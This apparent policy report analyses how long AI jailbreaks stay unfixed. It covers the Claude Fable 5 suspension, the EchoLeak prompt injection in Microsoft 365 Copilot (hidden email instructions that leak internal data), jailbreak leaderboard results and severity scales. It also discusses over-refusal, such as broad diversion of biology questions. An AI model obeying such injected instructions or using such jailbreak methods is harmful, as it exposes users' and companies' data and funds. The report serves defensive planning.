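The saving in cost is clear, but it is less certain that the final version is more secure than the previous one. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. If the final version were no more secure, that many attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly even chance of finding one or none. The paid red-teamers had found no universal jailbreaks for the previous version, but experts outside the bounty programme built some using automated tools and considerable effort.

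A new design also takes longer to check than a routine retraining. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version in the background on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 to measure how often it would refuse requests. The red-teamers' attacks all concerned weapons, so the results don't show how well a similar classifier would protect the retailer's refunds.

### What the safety margin costs

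A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold widens the safety margin, because a request then has to look more clearly safe to get through. This needs no retraining, and a developer could do it as a stopgap while preparing a better classifier. A wider margin also means that more jailbreaks turn out to be minor.

A wider margin blocks more legitimate requests. If a service receives one million harmless requests a day and its rate of false refusals rises by 0.1 percentage points, it blocks another 1,000 requests every day. A retailer with 20,000 harmless requests a day would block 20 more. If the wider margin also stopped ten attacks a day on the larger service, the developer would refuse 100 legitimate requests for each attack stopped. That may be reasonable if the attackers want help with biological weapons, but it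 is hard to justify if they want small refunds.

At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, the final design would refuse 500 of one million requests and the original design 730. These figures count every refusal, including correct ones. The 2025 work on the original design had reported a rate of 0.38%, or 3,800 refusals per million requests. Comparing 3,800 with 500 therefore exaggerates the newer design's improvement, since the researchers' own version of the original would refuse only 730.

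An average also doesn't show which users are refused. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results were among those affected. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its August 2026 update reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

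New threats can widen the margin again. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers in response to such threats. The spokesperson was discussing safeguards on the development of AI models, but the retailer could have the same problem if a fix for somebody else's jailbreak starts blocking its customers.

### Changing the model itself

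Teaching the existing model to refuse prompts that use a jailbreak technique requires a model update, and Ming and colleagues describe such retraining as expensive to repeat. The update changes the same weights that determine everything else the model does, so the developer has to retest its abilities, its treatment of harmless requests and its resistance to old jailbreaks. Customers also need to check that their own applications still work.

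The training may still miss variants. Peng and colleagues cite a method, meant to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers, that attackers publicly defeated within hours of its release. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that users can coax nearly any large language model into continuing after it has refused. The company says it relies on separate classifiers for its strongest protection against the most dangerous uses, because the classifiers keep working when the model's own refusals fail.

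There is little public evidence on how long this kind of fix takes. OpenAI put a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT about four weeks after the full release. That shows how soon a developer can release new weights after the old ones, but not how long it takes to turn a jailbreak report into a tested model update.

A new model lets the developer change the training more thoroughly, but it needs a full round of testing before release. Going by OpenAI's releases in April, July and September 2026, a customer might wait two or three months for the next model, and longer if the jailbreak report arrived too late to affect its training. The improvement can be large, as it was with Astra, but customers with a pinned version don't get it until they switch.

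Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. The company may rate such a jailbreak as more severe for that reason.

### Copies that nobody can recall

These fixes require the developer to control the computers running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that these models run on users' own computers without the internet, and that developers can't monitor them. The developer has no account to suspend and no server on which to install a classifier.

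The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. An attacker has good reason to keep the old version and can copy it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can also get past the safeguards through fine-tuning, so a copy that resists a known jailbreak may not stay resistant. The US telecommunications agency NTIA says that officials may struggle to monitor modified copies unless their makers publish them, and that nobody can feasibly reverse a release.

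Governments can restrict further distribution of an open-weight model. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could cover download platforms such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that run these models for customers. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to obtain, but copies on private machines would still work. The article also accepts that US law can't easily be enforced against companies and computers abroad.

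Waiting for these models to become obsolete doesn't help much either. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. A copy that someone downloads today will keep those abilities. Some researchers are therefore trying, before release, to make the safeguards harder to remove.

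An organisation that runs an open-weight model in its own product can still protect that product. Two of the three models in the Rapid Response experiment were open-weight, and the classifier in front of them was open too. The organisation could retrain such a classifier without waiting for the model's developer, but it would have to find the examples, test the result and install it itself. The fix would protect only its own copy of the model.

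### Long-term work or a few examples?

Google argues for treating jailbreaks as a long-term problem partly because of how it diagnoses them. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that reports sent through the feedback buttons include details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is the wrong format for such problems.

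Google has also said it finds jailbreak reports difficult to judge. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* announced plans to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. A bounty programme must do both before deciding whom to pay.

Research on defences partly supports Google. Peng and colleagues compare jailbreaks with a similar problem in image recognition, where thousands of papers over a decade brought only limited progress against deliberate attacks. Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers after Cunningham and colleagues found ways around the first version.

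The Rapid Response results, especially those on altered attacks, support Gleave and Barton-Cooper's reply that a few examples can be enough. Sangfor's experience with a product in use is further evidence. Its classifier learned from examples of attacks on Sangfor's customers, yet it scored between 92 and 97 on versions of three other techniques, which the researchers had reproduced from published work and kept out of its training.

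The two sides mostly describe different repairs. Google means training the model, while the evidence for fast fixes comes from classifiers that sit in front of it. The long-term problem is therefore a poor reason to handle individual reports slowly.

Google's feedback buttons might be enough to start a quick fix, because a report that includes the full conversation could supply the single example that Peng and colleagues needed for each technique. Kotsovinos and Flynn mention using reports for safety training but don't say whether Google also uses them to retrain classifiers, or how quickly.

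## How long the gap has lasted in documented cases

Public accounts of jailbreaks seldom give both the date of discovery and the date of the fix. The best-documented case dates from June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Even for this case, public accounts omit the day the researchers first succeeded and the day any customer confirmed the fix. For most other cases, the only firm date is when someone published a jailbreak or showed that an old one still worked.

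### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

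Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is Anthropic's largest outside investor and also sells access to its models, but it took the finding to the government. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) says Amazon reported the finding on 12 June, before informing Anthropic.

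On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written order imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

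Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false refusals. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July.

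### The argument over its severity

The government thought Anthropic had dismissed a serious warning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saying that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. An official added that other models were less capable than Mythos, so the government didn't regard them as national security threats.

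Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and found that several less capable models could also identify them. Every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's terms, this was a minor jailbreak. The company also objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

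Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software need to ask. She also said that Anthropic was not paying her (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026).

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker little that was new. It is less informative about what the technique could do, because Amazon's researchers may not have tested it fully. A government worried about a model as capable as Mythos had reason to ask what else the same prompts might get the model to produce. The evidence for Anthropic's side also comes largely through Anthropic, which ran the comparison and chose to show Moussouris the report.

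The two sides disagree less about the alleged refusal than their language suggests. Both say that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Anthropic kept it online until the order arrived. They disagree about whether the company had received enough information to justify withdrawing it. There was no agreed severity scale to settle the matter, but the Frontier Model Forum has since published a scale for comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

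In a separate, unresolved case, someone who posts jailbreaks under the name Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports Anthropic's response that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of the core safeguards. Schneier (2026), however, wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got past the restriction on cyberattacks within days. A developer that denies a jailbreak works has no reason to announce a fix, so a disputed case like this one may never have an end date.

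### Why the 19 days are not a repair time

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. This is the length of the suspension, which began with a government order after someone had already found the jailbreak, and ended when the government allowed the model back and Anthropic switched it on.

Anthropic built the classifier within that period. The company had already seen a demonstration of the technique when it published its statement on 12 June, which left at most 18 days before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier first worked. Government review took up some of the time, and the Miami Herald describes two weeks of negotiations in Washington. Sangfor retrains its much smaller classifier in 16 to 24 hours, so the engineering may have taken only part of the 18 days.

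The circumstances were also unusual because Anthropic's most capable public model was offline worldwide, which gave the company a strong reason to put this fix first. If the model had still been on sale, Anthropic might have given a jailbreak it considered minor a much lower priority. Government approval may have lengthened the process and the pressure to restore service probably shortened it, but outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger.

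Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 during the suspension, so it could do harm for only about three days, from the model's release to the evening of 12 June. But businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost access without notice to a model they had built into their daily work. British hospitals had also been using it, according to a member of Parliament quoted by IBTimes UK.

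If the retailer had run its agent on Fable 5, the agent could have been attacked for three days, and the retailer would then have gone 19 days without the model, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. If it had bought access through a cloud company, the outage would have lasted longer, because Anthropic gave no return date for those services.

Anthropic could, in principle, find out whether anyone else used the technique in those three days. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and on 12 June the model had been public for only three days. In its account of the episode, Anthropic doesn't say whether it searched for earlier uses or found any.

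### Prompt injection in workplace products

Prompt injection in a workplace product is a different kind of fault from a jailbreak. The vendor can often block the particular route the attack used, for example by stopping the product from sending data to outside addresses. The finder and the vendor also tend to handle it as a software flaw, which makes the dates of discovery and fix easier to establish.

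EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could read the email and leak internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

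OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent far more quickly, in one day, but they may have been easier to fix. Two cases are too few to show how long it normally takes to fix prompt injection flaws.

Neither repair made the underlying model immune to hidden instructions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a comparison by the safety company Gray Swan, which gave attackers up to 15 attempts to mislead each model. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. After a vendor fixes one injection flaw, an organisation using its product could therefore still be highly exposed to the next, depending on which model the product uses.

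### Published techniques that still work

Some jailbreaks remain usable long after publication, even on leading models. In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tested four leading models under the same conditions. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Some blocks contain the forbidden request, perhaps within a role-play, while others disguise the text or press the model to comply.

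The blocks can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts assembled. The forbidden requests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

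FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. Its summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower limit on that cost for the two models that withstood every attack.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
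|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. These amounts indicate how hard the search is, and an attacker with different tools would have different costs. But the models ranked the same when Timm and colleagues calculated the costs in other ways. The random attacks also revealed much of what the experts found, since across the two weaker models they almost always did best in the same areas as the expert attacks.

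A score of zero doesn't rule out jailbreaks that the sample missed. If one in 10,000 of the possible combinations worked, there would be about 10,000 working combinations, but 1,000 random attempts would probably find none. FAR.AI also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so its score of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with UK AISI finding universal jailbreaks when it tested that model.

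Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions of most techniques. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it has blocked a published prompt while the method behind it still works. The comparison doesn't show how long each gap lasted, because it doesn't record when each technique first appeared or when each developer learned of it. However, known methods still worked on two leading models in July 2026, while the same attacks failed on the other two.

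A new model doesn't necessarily close such gaps. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from the two stronger developers, had already withstood every attack in the test.

Timm and colleagues argue that Google and SpaceXAI could close these weaknesses with defences that other developers already use. If so, some gaps last more because a developer has given them low priority than because they are technically difficult to fix. FAR.AI privately gave the affected developers full transcripts of successful attacks, so both companies have examples they could use to train a classifier.

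Sometimes a jailbreak remains unfixed even after the developer releases a new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May 2026, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the same round of tests, low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

Known jailbreaks seem to have stopped working sooner on Anthropic's models. 0DIN (2026), which collects jailbreaks, reported that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the 91 were all among the original 130, 70% of the jailbreaks survived the first model update. The suspension interrupted the tests of Fable 5, so 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum. 0DIN promotes its own scanning tool, but its counts illustrate the risk of pinning a model version, since a customer that stayed on Opus 4.7 would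 have kept a model on which far more of the known jailbreaks worked.

Older studies also found both progress against jailbreaks and jailbreaks that persisted. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tried one well-known jailbreak on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The share of forbidden questions answered fell from 78% to 31% for GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-3.5. Those models and their safeguards are long out of date, so the figures can't predict how long a jailbreak would last now. They do show that a developer could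 make much more progress on one model than on another in the same three months.

### What the published dates leave out

The table below lists the individual cases with at least one useful date. It includes another jailbreak by Pliny, which Dataconomy (2025) reported. He announced it on X soon after OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, instead of submitting it privately. Blank cells mark dates missing from the public accounts.

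| Case | Found | Reported | Interim fix | Model update | Published | Who gives the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: Amazon's technique, Claude Fable 5 | By 11 June 2026 | 11 June 2026, to the US government | In use from 1 July 2026 | | 12 June 2026, in outline | Axios, Anthropic |
| Jailbreak: Pliny's disputed claim, Claude Fable 5 | | | | | June 2026 | VPNCentral |
| Jailbreak: Barton-Cooper's report, Grok | By October 2025 | October 2025 | | | | Gleave |
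| Jailbreak: Pliny's post, gpt-oss | By 6 August 2025 | | | | 6 August 2025 | Dataconomy |
| Jailbreak: public prompt, DeepSeek | | | | Still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Before 11 May 2026 | *Security Stress Test* |
| Prompt injection: EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | By January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 | | 11 June 2025 | Aim Security |
| Agent hijacking through security flaws: ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | July 2025 | Within one business day of the report | | 2025 | OpenAI |

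Only one of the five jailbreaks has a date for a fix, and a government order influenced that fix. A missing date doesn't prove that a jailbreak still works. Later Grok models were much better at resisting the technique that Barton-Cooper reported, but SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed a repair, and its other safeguards may have improved. For gpt-oss, no later fix could reach every downloaded copy.

Many cases are hidden because closed bounty programmes can keep the dates private even after a fix. These cases may include both very quick and very slow repairs. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly developers respond.

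Anthropic has made promises about how quickly it will respond to jailbreaks, but without a deadline for a working fix, so customers can't use them to estimate the gap in days. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

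The cases that become public are seldom ordinary. Fable 5 attracted attention because, according to IBTimes UK, the US government had never before used export controls to halt public access to a commercial AI model. Pliny's jailbreaks are public because he posts them. A technique that lets customers get refunds they aren't owed would be unlikely to reach the news, and the retailer's developer might never learn of it.

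Developers also test their fixes against different versions of an attack. Anthropic's figure of over 99% refers to the specific technique in Amazon's report. FAR.AI changed the wording of public attacks, which is a harder test. If one company records a jailbreak as fixed when the original prompt fails, and another waits until rewritten versions fail too, the first will appear to fix jailbreaks faster even if its customers are less safe.

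Unfixed jailbreaks distort any average further. Suppose researchers follow ten jailbreaks. Developers fix six of them after an average of 20 days, and the other four still work after 200 days. Counting only the six fixed jailbreaks gives an average of 20 days. Across all ten, the average is already at least 92 days, and it will keep rising until developers fix the last four.

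## Rating a jailbreak and calculating exposure

The published cases include too few dates to calculate a reliable average time from discovery to fix, so an organisation deploying AI has to plan with its own estimates. It needs to estimate how much damage a particular jailbreak could do and how often a jailbreak like it is likely to be unfixed. Two published scales rate the severity of jailbreaks, but they measure how much help an attacker gets with cyberattacks, which may have little to do with the organisation's losses.

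### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the framework before then.

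Both scales use the same four factors, under slightly different names. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Breadth is how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with. The other two factors are how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find the technique.

| Factor | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
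|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level output, or significant help to experts, with severe consequences | 0 means no improvement on existing tools; 3 means roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | 0 for a single action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if an expert must steer the model; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
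| Ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret; full score if it is public | 0 if finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

Anthropic distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at prompting. A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter may still produce work that speeds up an expert hacker, so it can score low on ease of use and high on capability gain. The capability gain score falls if many of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the correct ones.

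Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open one, or if it has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

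The Forum groups its factors into severity and likelihood, then adds the scores to reach a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. A famous jailbreak that anyone can use therefore shouldn't get a high rating if it offers attackers nothing new.

Under either scale, the rating can change before the jailbreak is fixed. In the retailer's timeline, the developer confirmed the technique before the researcher published it, so a discovery score from the day of confirmation would be too low after publication.

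### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else knew of it, the jailbreak would have been severe. The jailbreak's level would be zero if the model found the same flaw today, because every scanner detects it and the attacker would gain nothing.

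A moving baseline helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. But a jailbreak's rating can fall to zero while the technique still works, so a deploying organisation shouldn't treat a lower rating as a fix.

The baseline can also include other developers' models. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that helps someone overwhelm a website with traffic adds little because black-market services and less protected models already offer the same help. Weak safeguards at one developer can therefore lower the rating of a jailbreak at another. This fairly reflects the attacker's options, but it gives the second developer less reason to fix the jailbreak quickly. The Frontier Model Forum had recognised the difficulty of setting baselines before it wrote the scale. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left the "baselining challenge" as an open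 question and suggested that common industry practices might help.

An agreed rating scale might have narrowed the argument over Fable 5 without ending it. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's demonstration, so the jailbreak would have scored at or near zero for capability gain. The government could have replied that this score covered only what Amazon had tried.

### What the scales leave out

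The retailer can't use either scale to judge the severity of a jailbreak that releases refunds. The jailbreak gives attackers no new ability to carry out cyberattacks, so its capability gain is zero, and under Anthropic's draft the scoring stops there. A jailbreak that makes the agent reveal other customers' addresses could also score zero. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to the platform's own policies and ordinary security ratings.

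Software security has had a similar problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, and many organisations used it to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's first outline of its scale, points out that a CVSS score does not reflect whether attackers are using the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

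A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The jailbreak scales include no such forecast and base likelihood on how easy a technique is to find and use.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale for rating jailbreaks should also cover which systems and data the model can reach, and what it can do on its own. The same technique poses a very different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls live infrastructure. The newsletter predicts that deploying organisations will have to add this information themselves, and that most won't. The Forum published its version of a scale months later, and none of its four factors covers how the model is deployed.

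The newsletter also questions whether developers should control a scale that rates failures in their own products. It suggests that an independent body run the scale instead, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws. But the concern is reasonable, because a developer could give itself more time to fix a jailbreak by giving it a low score.

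0DIN has a scale that isn't limited to cyberattacks. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates a score out of 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects affected + 0.3 × quality of output)

The standard tests cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. Suppose a refund jailbreak worked perfectly on one model out of 15, from one developer out of six, but couldn't be adapted to other subjects. It would score about 3.5 on 0DIN's formula, however much money the retailer lost. The share of developers affected is still useful to the retailer, because switching to another developer's model may not help if the technique works there too.

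### A rating for local use

A deploying organisation can make its own rating of a jailbreak by scoring four factors: reach, access, reversibility and ease. Higher scores are worse, so a loss that nobody can undo gets a 3 for reversibility.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: who can get the attacker's text to the model? | A few employees | Registered customers | Anyone |
| Access: what can the jailbroken model read or do? | Nothing sensitive | Small payments or one customer's data | Large payments, many customers' data or changes to other systems |
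| Reversibility: can the organisation undo the result? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Partly | No |
| Ease: what does the attack take? | An expert and many attempts | Some skill or several attempts | Copying a published prompt |

Access and reversibility determine the damage, while reach and ease determine how likely an attack is. Adding the four scores could give an easy jailbreak that releases small refunds the same total as a difficult one that exposes every customer's address. It is safer to rank jailbreaks by potential damage first, then rank those with similar potential damage by likelihood.

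The retailer might rate three jailbreaks like this, with all the scores invented:

| What the jailbroken agent does | Reach | Access | Reversibility | Ease | Damage | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals other customers' orders | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Approves small refunds against the policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Writes malware | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The malware jailbreak could rank as critical on a cyber scale, but it ranks last for the retailer. Its main risk to the business is that the developer suspends the retailer's account. The retailer should still report it, because it could harm other people.

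Publication can raise reach and ease overnight, so the retailer should rescore both whenever a technique becomes public. Access and reversibility depend largely on how the retailer built its agent, so the retailer can reduce those scores before anyone discovers a jailbreak.

### How many jailbreaks are open at once

To plan for more than one jailbreak, the retailer needs to know the average rate λ (lambda) at which relevant jailbreaks arrive and the average time W that each stays open. A jailbreak is relevant if it works on the organisation's version of the model and could harm the organisation. The average number open at any moment is λ × W, a result from the mathematics of queues called Little's law.

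Over a long period of T days, λT jailbreaks arrive. Each stays open for an average of W days, for a total of λTW days of exposure. Dividing by T gives λW, the average number open on any one day. This holds whether jailbreaks arrive evenly or in bursts, as long as λ and W are stable over time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two relevant jailbreaks arrive each month and each stays open for three weeks. Two a month is 24 a year, or about 0.46 a week, so on average about 1.4 (0.46 × 3) are open at any time.

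An average of 1.4 doesn't mean that one is always open. If jailbreaks arrive at random and independently, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent random events. To find the chance that none is open, divide the past into many short intervals. For each interval, there is a small chance that a jailbreak arrived then and remains open now. These small chances add up to λW, and multiplying together the chances that each interval left nothing open gives e^(−λW), where e is about 2.718. The chance that at least one is open is therefore:

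1 − e^(−λW)

For the retailer, the chance that at least one jailbreak is open is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%. Halving the repair time halves the average number open, but this chance only falls to about 50%, because sometimes two or three are open together and closing one sooner still leaves the retailer exposed to the others.

| Average time open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
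|---|---|---|
| 1.6 days | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10.5 days | 0.7 | 50% |
| 21 days | 1.4 | 75% |
| 101 days | 6.6 | 99.9% |

At this arrival rate, the retailer would need an average gap of about a day and a half to bring the chance down to 10%. Sangfor's classifier takes 16 hours to retrain once staff start work on a threat, which leaves less than a day for someone to notice the jailbreak and for the fix to reach the retailer and pass its test. Faster repair would help, but the retailer should assume that a relevant jailbreak is open on most days. With the 101-day gap in its earlier timeline, it should assume that one is always open.

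The arrival rate is harder to estimate than the repair time, because nobody announces every jailbreak. The retailer can count those it finds in its own tests and those its developer or outside researchers report, but the total will be too low, so it should calculate its exposure at several rates. If each repair takes three weeks, one jailbreak a month gives a 50% chance that at least one is open, and four a month give a 94% chance.

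The jailbreak rate is unlikely to reach zero and stay there. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't include a rate, so the retailer can't use it to decide whether to assume one jailbreak a month or four.

### Slow repairs and clusters

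An average repair time can hide one jailbreak that stays open far longer than the rest. Suppose 24 jailbreaks arrive in a year. The developer fixes 23 of them in 14 days each and never fixes the last, which stays open for 365 days until the retailer replaces its model. The average time open is 28.6 days, about twice the typical repair time, and the unfixed jailbreak accounts for more than half of the exposure.

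| Repair times | Average time open | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 23 jailbreaks in 14 days, one in 365 days | 28.6 days | 1.9 |
| 23 jailbreaks in 7 days, one in 365 days | 21.9 days | 1.4 |
| 23 jailbreaks in 14 days, one in 60 days | 15.9 days | 1.0 |

Fixing the slowest jailbreak within 60 days reduces exposure more than fixing all the others twice as fast. A developer could therefore advertise a short typical repair time and still leave its customers exposed for most of the year. The retailer should ask how many jailbreaks remain unfixed and how old they are.

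The calculation would not work if the retailer never replaced the model, because W would have no stable value. If one permanent jailbreak were discovered each year, three would be open after three years. The chance of at least one being open would be 100%, however quickly the developer fixed other jailbreaks.

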